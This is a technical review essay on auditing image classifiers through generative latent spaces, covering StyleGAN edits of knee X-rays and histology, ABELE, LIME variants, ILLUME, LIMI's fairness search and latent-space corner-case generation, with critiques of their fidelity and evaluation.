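Schutte and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder and generator do not reconstruct histology patches perfectly. They suggest that StyleGAN fails to generate images of kinds that are rare in its training set, and note that the patches vary more than the knee X-rays do. They do not report how much information is lost in reconstruction.

Suppose a patch contains a few tumour cells among many lymphocytes, a mixture that is rare in the training set. The encoder may give it the code of an ordinary lymphocyte patch, so the regression predicts no tumour. If the network, which receives the original image, detects the tumour, the audit flags a correct result because of the encoder's error, as it would with the lost fracture cavities. If the network also misses the tumour, the two models agree and the audit doesn't flag the missed cancer.

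The auditor could not tell from a high AUC whether the regression fails on the rare mixture. If the mixture makes up 2% of the tumour patches, the regression can rank all of those patches below all the healthy tissue and its AUC will fall by at most 0.02.

The encoder may be the easiest part to improve, since Schutte and colleagues trained it only on generated images. *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* describes an encoder for stained tissue that learned to map both synthetic and real images into StyleGAN's space W, with codes that captured colour, texture and cell type. Another option is to search for each image's code, but this does not help with kinds of images the generator never learned. Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues used such a search for brain scans and chest X-rays in *medXGAN* (2022), and lost many details on images that were unusually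 zoomed in.

Their search also rewards a code if the classifier's output is the same for the reconstruction as for the original. This narrows the reconstruction gap by design, but the output may still have a different cause in each image, because the search may settle on a code whose image produces the same output through some other feature.

Sharper reconstructions can also be misleading when the added detail is not in the latent codes. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, edit medical images with StyleGAN2 and refine both the code and the generator's internal feature maps. On healthy brain scans, this refinement cut the mean squared error of the reconstructions from 0.004 to 0.0002. But a simple model fitted to the codes would not receive the detail recovered in the feature maps, so an auditor who measured the reconstruction gap on refined images would underestimate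 how much information the simple model is missing.

### One knee over six years

The main evidence that the edits are medically meaningful comes from one knee X-ray. When Schutte and colleagues moved its code towards higher severity, the joint space narrowed and bone spurs appeared. They compared the edited images with X-rays of the same patient taken 12, 24 and 72 months later and judged the change to be a biologically plausible progression. They also ran Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most influence a network's output. It marked the outer side of the joint but could not show how that area would have to change. On two histology patches, the edits made tumour cells appear and lymphocytes disappear, or the reverse. Schutte and colleagues conclude that both networks learned clinically relevant features.

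The later X-rays support the narrower claim that, for this patient, the direction α leads from a milder knee to a worse one in roughly the way the disease did. But a direction could do that without any connection to the network. Han and colleagues produced plausible progressions without using a classifier to make the images. For a new knee, they found the knees with the most similar codes, took the difference between each one's first and later codes, scaled it to the time span they wanted, and added the average to the new knee's code. So an edited knee can resemble the patient's later X-rays because the generator has learned what arthritis looks like, regardless of what the network relies on.

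Han and colleagues also tested their images far more thoroughly, on 1,290 patients whose X-rays the model had not seen. Scores computed from the predicted images identified the knees that would worsen by more than one grade with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on the first X-rays. Seven radiologists attempted the same task, and when they could also see the predicted X-ray, their average sensitivity rose from 42.1% to 51.6% and their specificity from 72.3% to 88.6%. The model sometimes predicted worsening correctly but drew it on the wrong side of the knee. A comparison with one patient would probably not reveal such an error.

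Other features change along with the disease. Some of Han and colleagues' predicted X-rays showed more soft tissue around the knee, a sign of weight gain. If a sequence of edits narrows the joint, enlarges the spurs and adds soft tissue all at once, the auditor cannot tell which feature the network responds to. The auditor would need to change one feature at a time and query the network after each change.

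The date of an X-ray may be a further confounder. Medical Independent (2025) reported on a study by Hill, Koback and Schilling, who trained ResNet18 networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans or beer. The networks reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73, although a knee shows no plausible evidence of either habit. Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, states that the X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which also supplied the X-rays used by Schutte and colleagues. According to Healthcare in Europe, Hill said the algorithm could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

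If the equipment or its settings changed between a patient's first and later X-rays, an edit that makes a knee look more like the later ones may add traces of the date as well as arthritis, and a radiologist may not be able to see those traces. Patients whose grade stayed the same for 72 months would make a useful control. Their later X-rays differ from their first ones in date but not in severity, so the auditor can check whether the network's score still rises over time.

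Realism also doesn't establish what the network uses. Three radiologists tried to tell Schutte and colleagues' generated knee X-rays from real ones and were right 58% of the time on average, not far above guessing. This tested the generator, not the edited X-rays or the regression. Convincing synthetic knee X-rays are not unusual, as the title of *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* indicates. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an edited image may reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier's, and that high realism can obscure the evidence the classifier used.

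Schutte and colleagues also suggest that their method could eventually reveal biases, though neither of their experiments uncovered one. A shortcut shows up in an edit only if it survives encoding, varies along α and is visible in the generated image. Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) give an example of such a shortcut in *CheXplaining in Style*. When they edited healthy chest X-rays until a classifier detected an enlarged heart, a pacemaker appeared in one of the edited images.

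They read this as a sign that the classifier associates pacemakers with heart disease. It may well, but pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur in the same patients, so a generator could produce them together even if the device had no effect on the classifier's output. Removing the pacemaker from the edited image and running the classifier again would help distinguish between these explanations.

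Edits can also make people trust a model more than they should. In a reader study for *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which edits chest X-rays through the codes of an autoencoder, one reader reported that for most conditions the edits increased confidence that the model was using the same features as a radiologist. That general impression is less useful for an audit than the cases the same reader found in which the model correctly predicted a mass but had missed some large masses in the image.

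### Flip rates instead of agreement

Later medical studies improved the images and tested them on more cases, but none of those discussed here reports how often a simple model on latent codes gives the same label as the audited classifier on real images. They usually report a flip rate, the share of images whose label changes after editing.

For their chest X-rays, Atad and colleagues queried the classifier directly instead of fitting a surrogate. They moved codes a fixed distance both ways along each of the eight main directions of variation in StyleGAN's style space and ran the classifier on the resulting images. For three conditions (an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung tissue), these edits could change the label of 91% to 95% of 600 images. An older search that tries every style coordinate separately reached 94% to 96% but took 12 hours instead of five minutes.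 Radiologists examined ten images from the healthy class after edits along the three strongest directions for each condition, and found most of the main signs they had listed beforehand.

A flip rate for the audited network fills a gap left by Schutte and colleagues, but it can be high even when the surrogate regression fits the network badly. Suppose that for every healthy knee the regression's answer changes at λ = 1 and the network's at λ = 4. At λ = 5 the flip rate is 100%, although the two models disagree about every image between 1 and 4. An auditor who already has the edited sequences can record the λ at which each model's answer changes for each patient. If the network's answer usually changes at a much higher λ than the regression's, the regression's boundary is in the wrong place, even if its direction is useful.

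Dravid and colleagues come closest to reporting agreement. Their generator takes one code for anatomy and another for disease, with a disease code of zero specifying a healthy image. They train it to produce images that a fixed classifier assigns to the specified class. On 4,000 generated images for each dataset, the classifier's label matched the specified class 99.2% of the time for brain scans and 93.7% for chest X-rays. Three quarters of the images were meant to show disease, so a classifier that labelled every image "diseased" would have matched 75% of the time.

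On real images, the same classifiers were right only 85.2% and 75.0% of the time. The generator probably produces few of the borderline cases that make real scans difficult, since its training rewards clear examples of each class. High agreement on generated images is therefore a poor guide to how many flags to expect in a hospital. Dravid and colleagues caution that their images show what the classifier has learned, including its biases and errors, rather than what the disease looks like.

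*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weight vector, but in the codes of a diffusion autoencoder. In the tissue-type experiment, however, the logistic regression is itself the classifier being explained, so there is no second model to compare it with.

He and Gori leave out the audited classifier because, they argue, edits guided by a classifier can inherit its shortcuts. Their method instead learns from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. It splits each code into a part that the two sets share and a part specific to one of them, then swaps the specific parts between images. A separate classifier, trained only for the evaluation, accepted 95.3% of the scans with an added tumour and 91.4% of those with a tumour removed. These figures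 measure the quality of the edits, not the behaviour of any audited network.

Such edits could still serve as a control in an audit. The auditor would make two edited versions of each scan, one along the surrogate's weight vector and one with He and Gori's method, and run the audited network on both. If the network's output changes only for the first version, the network may depend on something other than the tumour, and a radiologist can compare the two images to look for it.

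## Small decision trees around one image: ABELE

Guidotti and colleagues' method, ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars), fits a new decision tree around each image. Schutte and colleagues' regression, by contrast, has a single weight vector, so it moves every patient's X-ray in the same latent direction. ABELE needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any image classifier.

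### From an image to a rule

ABELE first encodes the image x with an adversarial autoencoder, which gives a short code z = E(x). It then generates a set H of similar codes with a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps those that score best on a chosen measure. H must contain both codes whose images get the same label as x and codes whose images get a different one, so that a decision tree can learn to separate them.

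Some of these codes would decode to implausible images, so ABELE passes each code to the autoencoder's discriminator and drops any that score below 0.5. The generator decodes each remaining code h into an image G(h), and the classifier f labels that image. ABELE then fits a decision tree g to predict the label f(G(h)) from h.

The conditions on z's path through the tree form the rule for x. The counter-rules are the paths that end in a different label and have the fewest conditions that z violates. ABELE then draws new random codes, keeps the plausible ones that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule, and decodes them into images. The reviewer receives exemplars, which should get the same label as x, and counter-exemplars, which should get a different one.

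In an invented example, a classifier labels a handwritten digit "nine" and the encoder gives it the code z = (0.3, −1.1, 0.3, 0.9). The search produces 200 nearby codes, and the discriminator rejects 40 of them. Of the images decoded from the other 160, the classifier labels 90 as nines, 50 as fours and 20 as sevens. The tree divides them as follows.

| Conditions | Tree's label | Nines | Fours | Sevens | Conditions z violates |
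|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≤ −0.4 and z₃ > 0.1 | nine | 84 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| z₂ ≤ −0.4 and z₃ ≤ 0.1 | four | 4 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ > −0.4 and z₁ ≤ 1.0 | four | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| z₂ > −0.4 and z₁ > 1.0 | seven | 0 | 1 | 17 | 2 |

The top row is the rule for this digit. The next two rows tie as the nearest counter-rules because z violates one condition of each. Counting violations ignores how far z has to move, even though z₃ has to fall by only 0.2 to satisfy the first counter-rule and z₂ has to rise by 0.7 to satisfy the second. The tree doesn't use the fourth coordinate.

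A reviewer could learn nothing about the handwriting from the numbers alone, but the auditor could decode (0.3, −1.1, 0, 0.9) and might find that the loop of the nine has opened at the top. In a similar case from Guidotti and colleagues' experiments, which used a real nine, the network still labelled images very close to a four as "nine" as long as the top of the loop stayed closed. It labelled a version with a gap there "four" and a version with too thin a lower part "seven". The classifier and the tree gave different labels for five of the 40 codes in the second row, so the auditor should also run the classifier on each decoded image before presenting it as a counter-exemplar.

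### A saliency map made from exemplars

ABELE also returns a saliency map, an overlay that marks which parts of the image matter for its label. Its value at pixel i is

$$s[i] = \operatorname{median}_{h}\big(x[i] - G(h)[i]\big),$$

taken over the exemplars. Where the image and the exemplars look alike, Guidotti and colleagues read the area as one that must stay as it is for the label to hold. Where they differ, the area can change without affecting the label. The map for a nine, for example, indicated that its loop could be more compact but that its leg had to stay.

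Because x is the same in every term, the map is the image minus the median exemplar. The map will show any detail that the generator cannot reproduce as an area that can change without affecting the label. Suppose a network labels a knee diseased if it has either a narrowed joint or a bone spur. The patient has only the spur, and the generator cannot reproduce spurs. The exemplars labelled diseased will then have narrowed joints and no spurs. The map will mark the spur as unimportant, although erasing it from the X-ray would reverse the network's label.

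### What the experiments measured

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of objects and animals). For each dataset they trained a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The reconstruction errors below are root mean square differences between an image's pixels and those of its reconstruction.

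| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the latent code | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the random forest | 96.9% | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Accuracy of the neural network | 99.2% | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Reconstruction error, training images | 39.80 | 27.41 | 20.26 |
| Reconstruction error, test images | 43.64 | 30.15 | 45.12 |

Guidotti and colleagues compared ABELE's fidelity with LIME's. For the random forests, ABELE's trees were more faithful on all three datasets. For the neural networks, LIME was slightly more faithful, but ABELE's fidelity varied much less from image to image. They conclude that ABELE is more faithful overall, which seems too strong because the result depends on the type of classifier. LIME's linear model also takes image patches as input rather than codes, so the two methods were presumably scored against different sets of altered images.

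Guidotti and colleagues measure a tree's fidelity by how often its labels match the classifier's on the decoded neighbours in H, so the score leaves out the reconstruction gap. The tree was also trained on H, and they don't mention holding any of it out, so the score may be too high even for decoded images. To guard against the reconstruction gap, an auditor can check that f(x), f(G(z)) and g(z) are the same label before using the rule to explain f(x). Testing the tree on new codes from a second run of the search would give a fairer estimate of its fidelity.

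The gap is especially worrying for CIFAR-10, where the autoencoder's error more than doubled from training to test images. On the other two datasets it rose by only about a tenth. Guidotti and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 80% of the dataset's 10,000 test images and evaluated the explanations on the other 20%, so the higher error applies to the photographs they explained. Eight thousand photographs are probably too few to learn how to compress 3,072 colour values into 16 numbers. The error on MNIST was almost as high, but a digit can stay legible with misplaced or blurred strokes, so finding out whether reconstruction changes the classifier's answers requires running it on the reconstructions. Guidotti and colleagues do not report how often the answers changed.

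To measure stability, they added random black and white pixels to images and divided the change in the saliency map by the change in the image, so lower values mean more stable maps. For the neural networks, ABELE averaged 0.38 on MNIST, 0.46 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.58 on CIFAR-10, while LIME averaged between 1.5 and 1.9. A much simpler method, which computes a map from the network's gradients, scored better than ABELE on Fashion-MNIST (0.42) and CIFAR-10 (0.47).

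These figures measure only the stability of the maps, and the tree could split on different coordinates each time without much effect on the figures. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the stability to the autoencoder, a model also used to remove noise from images. But if a classifier is sensitive to noise and the encoder discards it, the explanation will stay the same while the classifier's behaviour changes. An auditor looking for that fault would want the explanation to change too.

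As a substitute for testing ABELE with people, Guidotti and colleagues gave each unseen image the label of the most similar exemplar or counter-exemplar. With one to four examples, this worked better than using representative images selected from the dataset, but with more examples, one of the selection methods did better. The test measures how well a few exemplars represent their true classes, so it leaves open whether a person who studies them can predict what the classifier will do.

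### Skin lesions and a code of 256 numbers

In *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics* (2024), Metta, Beretta and colleagues applied ABELE to a ResNet that distinguishes eight kinds of skin lesion. Their first autoencoder performed poorly, mainly because of mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of images. They then trained it in stages, from images of 7 by 7 pixels up to 224 by 224, with a code of 256 numbers. The reconstruction error still ranged from 0.08 to 0.24, depending on how common the type of lesion was. Explanations may therefore be least reliable for rare lesions, which doctors also have the least experience with.

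One published rule for an ordinary mole has six conditions, including "coordinate 7 is above −1.01" and "coordinate 99 is at most 0.07". The counter-rule changes only the condition on coordinate 7 and predicts basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Metta and colleagues keep such rules out of the interface and show users the decoded images instead.

The label figures for this mole's neighbourhood add up to 100, as they do in the other published case. If they are counts rather than percentages, the tree chose its conditions from 256 coordinates using only 100 codes, and some conditions could easily be accidental. Suppose a branch holds ten codes, five from each of two classes. A coordinate unrelated to the class has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly with one threshold, so among 256 unrelated coordinates, about two should do so by chance. An auditor could run the search several times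 and trust only the conditions that recur.

Metta and colleagues asked medical experts, novices and laypeople to rate their confidence in the ResNet's answer before and after seeing ABELE's explanation. They report that explanations increased trust and confidence, particularly among experts and highly educated participants. One of the ten cases was deliberately misclassified and came with misleading examples, and experts trusted the system less after receiving this wrong advice. Higher confidence helps an auditor only if the explanation is faithful to the classifier, which the ratings don't measure. The survey also asked participants to classify an unlabelled lesion using exemplars, but that mostly tests whether the generator produces recognisable lesions.

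### How the neighbourhood shapes the explanation

A local surrogate describes the classifier only on the images used to fit it. In the digit example, a search limited to codes with z₂ ≤ −0.4 would give a tree with a single split, on z₃. The auditor would not learn that there is a second way for the nine to become a four, or that it can become a seven.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, examined this choice for LIME and its unrealistic patched images. They first used artificial data, with a random forest separating two overlapping crescents of points. Around each of 50 points, they drew samples that ranged from evenly spread to distributed like the original data. As the samples became more like the original data, the fitted linear model became more like one trained on original data from the same area.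 The design of the experiment makes this result largely expected, as they partly concede, and the result doesn't show that the model trained on original data describes the forest better.

For photographs, they could not sample from the real distribution, so they blurred patches, added noise or changed the contrast instead of painting the patches over. They also tried weighting the altered copies by MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to a person, in place of LIME's usual distance, which depends only on which patches have changed. They tested a Vision Transformer classifier on 25 reference images and distorted versions of each. They counted an explanation as robust if it was similar for an image and its distorted version.

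With MS-SSIM, explanations were more robust on average for every type of distortion and every way of altering patches. With LIME's usual distance, matching the alteration to the distortion, for example by blurring patches when the image was blurred, gave equal or better robustness, but this advantage did not hold with MS-SSIM. So even on robustness, the case for realistic sampling is mixed. Robustness is also a weak test, because an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score.

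ABELE's neighbourhood is more realistic, because it consists entirely of decoded images that have passed the discriminator. This realism can hide which feature the network uses. Suppose narrowed joints and bone spurs always occur together in real knees, and a network responds only to spurs. In a neighbourhood of realistic X-rays, either sign predicts the network's score equally well. Ridge regression, the linear model that Kleinlein and colleagues used, keeps the squared weights small and would give the two signs equal weight. An image with narrowing and no spur would show which sign the network uses, but it is unrealistic, and the discriminator may reject its code. An auditor who suspects this problem can lower the discriminator's threshold and see whether the rule changes.

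### Surrogates with curves instead of steps

A tree that splits on one coordinate at a time can only approximate a diagonal boundary with steps, and a linear model cannot follow a bend. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) therefore replaces LIME's linear model with regression splines, which join straight pieces of different slopes at points chosen from the data. Its method, HF-LIME, also draws samples directly from the area around the case, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant points little weight.

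Across five tabular datasets and three kinds of classifier, HF-LIME's average error in reproducing the classifier's probabilities was 65% lower than LIME's. An earlier method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear model and reduced the error by 47%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of points. Replacing the linear model with splines removed about a third of the remaining error. How much the splines helped depended on the width of the neighbourhood. For a neural network on diabetes data, they reduced the error from LEMON's 0.015 to 0.001 in the narrowest neighbourhood, but only from 0.192 to 0.185 in the widest.

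This may not carry over to latent codes, which are usually much longer than the rows of these tables. If an auditor draws points evenly from a ball around a code of four numbers, half of them lie more than 84% of the way to the edge. With 512 numbers, half lie more than 99.8% of the way. Nearly all the "nearby" images are then about as far from the original as the auditor allowed, and the surrogate learns very little about anything closer. Shrestha and colleagues weight their samples towards the centre, but weighted samples also concentrate at a distance from it. Short codes like ABELE's four or sixteen numbers make it easier to sample a neighbourhood, but they give poorer reconstructions.

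### ILLUME: one surrogate, adjusted for each case

A separate local surrogate for every image takes time and makes explanations hard to compare. ILLUME, presented by Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, fits one global surrogate and adjusts its input for each case. A neural network, the meta-encoder, receives a case x and returns a matrix W(x), which converts x into a latent code:

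$$z = W(x)\,x.$$

The matrix differs from case to case, so the conversion can follow curved patterns across the dataset, but for any one case the code is a weighted sum of the original features. A logistic regression with weights β then learns the black-box classifier's answers from all the codes together. Its log-odds are, leaving out the constant,

$$\sum_r \beta_r z_r = \sum_j \Big(\sum_r \beta_r W_{rj}(x)\Big) x_j,$$

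and the quantity in brackets is the weight of original feature j for this case. A decision tree can take the place of the regression, in which case ILLUME converts its thresholds back into ranges for the original features. The training objective asks for codes that preserve which cases are similar in their features and in the classifier's answers, and for matrices that change little between similar cases.

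Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME only on tabular data, using 18 real datasets and a set of synthetic ones with known correct explanations. On synthetic data with four features, ILLUME's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.59 to the correct ones (1 is a perfect match in direction), versus 0.42 for LIME and 0.30 for SHAP. With 64 features, of which 16 were informative, ILLUME scored 0.08, the same as a plain logistic regression on the original features, while LIME scored 0.05 and SHAP 0.03.

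On the real datasets, ILLUME's weights were almost as robust to small changes in the input as LIME's (0.96 against 0.98), and the similarity of its weights between cases matched the similarity of the classifier's outputs much more closely than LIME's did. LIME had been the least stable method in Guidotti and colleagues' tests on images, so a method that is stable on one kind of data or by one measure may not be stable on another. Once trained, ILLUME explained a case in a few milliseconds, whereas LIME needed several seconds or more.

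When the surrogate's label differs from the classifier's, ILLUME substitutes the explanation of the nearest case that has the same classifier label and on which the two models agree. Piaggesi and colleagues describe this as perfect fidelity, but the surrogate matched the classifier on only 88% of the synthetic cases with four features and 73% of those with 64, so 12% and 27% of the explanations would come from other cases. This would defeat the purpose of an audit based on disagreement, so an auditor would need to record the disagreements before the substitution.

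ILLUME shows that, for tables, one surrogate can serve a whole dataset and still give case-by-case explanations that compete with those of local methods. It is untested on images, and its design assumes that the original features mean something to a reader, as age and income do. With images of 256 by 256 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, each image would need a matrix of over a million entries, and its explanation would be a weight for each pixel. An auditor could instead use an existing latent code as the input x, but the explanation would then be a list of weights on latent coordinates, which a person could interpret only by decoding changes to them, as with ABELE. Accuracy also fell steeply between four and 64 features, so it is doubtful that ILLUME would work well on codes of 512 numbers.

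## Using latent directions to search for unfair and failing inputs

An auditor can also use a simple model to decide which inputs to test. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fits a linear boundary in latent space to find people whose label changes when only their gender, race or age is changed. Le Coz and colleagues (2022) searched StyleGAN2's latent space for changes that make a digit classifier fail. Both methods query the classifier on every input they generate, so the search can start from a crude approximation of the classifier.

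### From a flat boundary to pairs of people

Xiao and colleagues' method, LIMI, looks for individual discrimination, where two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute receive different labels. Most of the experiments use tabular data, with four datasets covering income (Adult), credit risk (Credit), sales of bank deposits (Bank) and health care needs (Meps). The generative model is CTGAN, a GAN for tables that turns a latent code z into a row describing an invented person.

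LIMI first draws a million codes, generates a row from each and queries the classifier. It keeps the codes on which the classifier's score is above 0.7 and assembles 50,000 for each label, repeating some if a label is rare. A linear support vector machine fitted to these 100,000 codes gives a flat boundary, $w^\top z + b = 0$, with w scaled to length 1. LIMI then moves each of the million codes onto this boundary and adds a probe on either side:

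$$z_0 = z - (w^\top z + b)\,w, \qquad z_\pm = z_0 \pm \lambda w.$$

The quantity in brackets is the distance from z to the boundary, so one subtraction moves z onto the boundary. Near the classifier's real boundary, a small change to the input can change the label, and Xiao and colleagues expect that changing gender will often do so. The probes, with λ set to 0.3, allow for small errors in the position of the flat boundary. For each of the three codes in turn, LIMI generates the row, overwrites the protected attribute and queries the classifier on both versions. If the labels differ, it records the pair.

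Suppose that, along the line through one code, a classifier approves loans to men from 0.20 beyond the flat boundary but to women only from 0.35. At the boundary, it refuses both. At the probe 0.3 beyond the boundary, it approves the man and refuses the woman, so LIMI finds the pair. If the classifier approved women from 0.28 instead, men and women would get the same label at all three points LIMI tests, and LIMI would miss the unequal treatment between 0.20 and 0.28.

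### A poor fit and a large yield

For neural networks, the flat boundary reached an AUC above 93% on the 100,000 high-confidence codes for three of the four datasets, and above 84% on the full million. The higher figures overstate the boundary's accuracy because they come from the codes used to fit it, and because dropping the low-confidence codes removed many of those closest to the classifier's own boundary, where LIMI then searches. For the network trained on the Credit data, the AUC was 82.16% on the selected codes and 67.82% on the million. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size (600 rows) and suspect that the network overfitted.

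The Credit network nevertheless produced the most discriminatory pairs. The last column below shows the share of rows in the original data whose label changes with the protected attribute.

| Data and attribute | AUC on a million codes | Pairs found by LIMI | Original rows affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 86.43% | 132,018 | 16.31% |
| Adult, age | 86.43% | 148,221 | 26.92% |
| Bank, age | 85.61% | 145,901 | 27.94% |
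| Meps, gender | 84.09% | 109,701 | 11.72% |
| Credit, gender | 67.82% | 164,569 | 15.50% |
| Credit, age | 67.82% | 261,504 | 42.17% |

Changing the age changes the network's answer for 42% of the real applicants in the Credit data, so even a badly aimed search would find many pairs. For a random forest trained on the Meps data, the flat boundary had an AUC of 97.20% on the million codes, but LIMI found only 3,958 pairs in an hour, hardly more than the 3,865 found by an older method. Slower queries may account for part of this. The number of pairs found is therefore a poor measure of how well the surrogate fits.

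Xiao and colleagues tested what the fitted boundary contributes by replacing it with a random one. On the Adult data, the average yield fell from 56,637 pairs to 8,418. The higher figure matches their results for λ = 0, so the comparison apparently left out the side probes. With the probes, the average was about 122,000. Fitting the boundary multiplied the yield by nearly seven, and the probes roughly doubled it again. But a random boundary may move codes away from the region where the classifier's answers change, so a stricter test would compare LIMI with codes left where they were drawn.

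Compared with six earlier methods, LIMI found 9.42 times as many pairs on average and worked 8.71 times as fast. Its rows also resembled the original data more closely, scoring over 80% on a similarity measure, while no other method reached 75%. Realistic rows matter because an unfair decision about an implausible case, such as a ten-year-old borrower, reveals little about how a bank's model treats its customers. Retraining on a sample of the pairs also reduced the share of original Adult rows whose label changed with race from 16.31% to 8.63%.

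The yield of a search can be much higher than the rate of discrimination among applicants, so an auditor should not report it as that rate. Suppose a classifier discriminates in 40% of cases within a narrow band that contains 2% of applicants, and nowhere else. A search that moves every code into the band will succeed in 40% of its attempts, although the problem affects only 0.8% of applicants. Estimating the rate among applicants requires a random sample or the original data, as in the last column of the table.

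### What else changes in a face

In tabular data, an auditor can change a person's gender and leave every other entry alone. The resulting record can be inconsistent, for example if another column still lists a woman as a husband. Xiao and colleagues checked for such links and found that the protected attributes correlated only weakly with the others on average, though a weak average doesn't rule out a strong correlation between two particular attributes.

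An image has no entry for gender. For faces, Xiao and colleagues fitted a second flat boundary, which separates male from female faces in the latent space of a GAN, and reflected each code across it:

$$z' = z - 2\,(w_p^\top z + b_p)\,w_p.$$

The new code lies on the other side of the gender boundary, at the same distance as the old one. Xiao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that detects smiles, trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs. In an hour, LIMI found about 5,000 discriminatory cases among 50,000 tests. In the published examples, the network labels the men "not smiling" and the women "smiling", and the researchers conclude that it is biased towards predicting smiles for women.

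Querying the network establishes that two faces receive different labels, but not that they differ only in gender. The reflection changes everything that varies along $w_p$, which could include hair, make-up or the smile itself. A change in the smile would be especially misleading here because LIMI has just moved the codes close to the boundary between smiling and not smiling. Let $w_s$ be the direction, also of length 1, in which faces really smile more, and c the cosine of the angle between it and $w_p$. The reflection moves the code along $w_s$ by

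$$-2\,(w_p^\top z + b_p)\,c.$$

For a face at distance 1 from the gender boundary and c = 0.2, this comes to 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 between the flat boundary and a side probe. A classifier that ignored gender and judged every smile correctly could then label the two faces differently, because one of them smiles more.

The simplest check is to have people label the smile in both images without telling them the network's answers. The auditor can also remove the smile from the edit by replacing $w_p$ with $w_p - c\,w_s$, rescaling the result to length 1, and refitting the gender boundary to match. The direction $w_s$ must come from human labels. Using the surrogate's weights $w$ instead would keep the surrogate's score constant during the edit, which could remove the effect the auditor is looking for if the network does rely on gender.

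As a further control, the auditor can move each code the same distance in a random direction and count how often the label changes. If it changed in 8% of cases, the 10% found with the gender reflection would be weak evidence of bias. The auditor should also count how many of the changes under the gender reflection favour men and how many favour women, because a network that is only sensitive to small edits near its decision boundary should favour each about equally often.

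Some newer methods check what an edit has changed. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which changes one of StyleGAN's style coordinates at a time and runs the classifier on the edited image. If the classifier's score for its answer falls by more than 40%, a vision-language model compares the original and edited images. For a classifier that detects glasses, it checks whether the edit changed the glasses or something else. Detect takes a majority vote over several images for each coordinate. In one example, an edit changed mainly the eyebrows and not the glasses, so Detect labelled that coordinate irrelevant to the task and the classifier's response to it a shortcut.

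Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no coordinate perfectly isolates one feature. If an edit clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes the eyebrows, Detect treats it as a change to the glasses, and would miss a classifier that responded to the eyebrows. When they compared the vision-language models with human annotators, they found that judging what an edit had changed was harder for the models than relabelling an image. They consider general-purpose models unreliable for specialised subjects such as medical images, and use a version of Detect without them there. In an audit of knee X-rays, a radiologist would have to judge what each edit had changed.

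### Directions in which accuracy falls

Le Coz and colleagues needed no protected attribute and no surrogate. They trained StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of them clean and half first blurred and then overlaid with noise. The generator takes the digit's class as an input, so the true label of each generated image is known, at least in principle. They then calculated how the classifier's score for the true class i responds to each style coordinate $s_j$, averaged over many images:

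$$r_j = \operatorname{mean}_{s}\; \frac{\partial\, f_i(G(s))}{\partial s_j}.$$

On average, increasing the coordinate lowers the score if $r_j$ is negative, and decreasing it lowers the score if $r_j$ is positive. The highest-ranked coordinates are the directions of failure. Correctly and incorrectly classified images had visibly different distributions along the top three coordinates, but not along three random ones.

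Le Coz and colleagues produced failures, which they call corner cases, by starting from the average code for a digit and changing one influential coordinate until the score for the true class fell to 0.50. In one series of images, changing each of the ten most influential coordinates added noise in three cases, deformed the digit in three, hid part of it in three and made it fainter in one. The search therefore went beyond the blur and noise they had added to the data, and it produced deformed digits that a standard set of image filters could not have produced.

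In the abstract, Le Coz and colleagues also promise corner cases that combine several kinds of corruption. The training images combine blur with noise, so a single coordinate could control both. But the published examples change one coordinate at a time, and the paper mentions changing many together only as a way to find new cases. Le Coz and colleagues come closer to combined corruptions when they compare two classifiers, one trained on clean digits and one on corrupted digits. They measured the distance from each generated image's code to the centre of the correctly classified codes, counting only the most influential coordinates (100, for example), and plotted accuracy against this distance. The classifier trained on clean digits lost accuracy faster as the distance grew.

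The result is plausible, but Le Coz and colleagues note that the centre and the coordinates vary from curve to curve, so the same distance can represent different damage. To compare two classifiers, an auditor could run both on the same images, sampled along each classifier's failure directions, and count the images that only one classifies correctly. The curves are more useful for showing that robustness depends on the digit. Threes and nines were harder than zeros and sevens.

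Some of the corner cases may not be errors. Le Coz and colleagues observed that fours usually failed because of noise or deformation, whereas threes turned into eights, ones or fives. If a generated three has become an eight, the classifier should change its answer. As with the smiling faces, the query finds changes in the classifier's answer, and a person has to judge whether each change is an error.

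The averaging can also hide a weakness. Digits may become harder to read if they slant too far either way. In a collection with both left-slanting and right-slanting digits, slanting every digit further in one direction lowers the score for some images and raises it for others. The average effect may then be close to zero, and the search would miss slant. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this.

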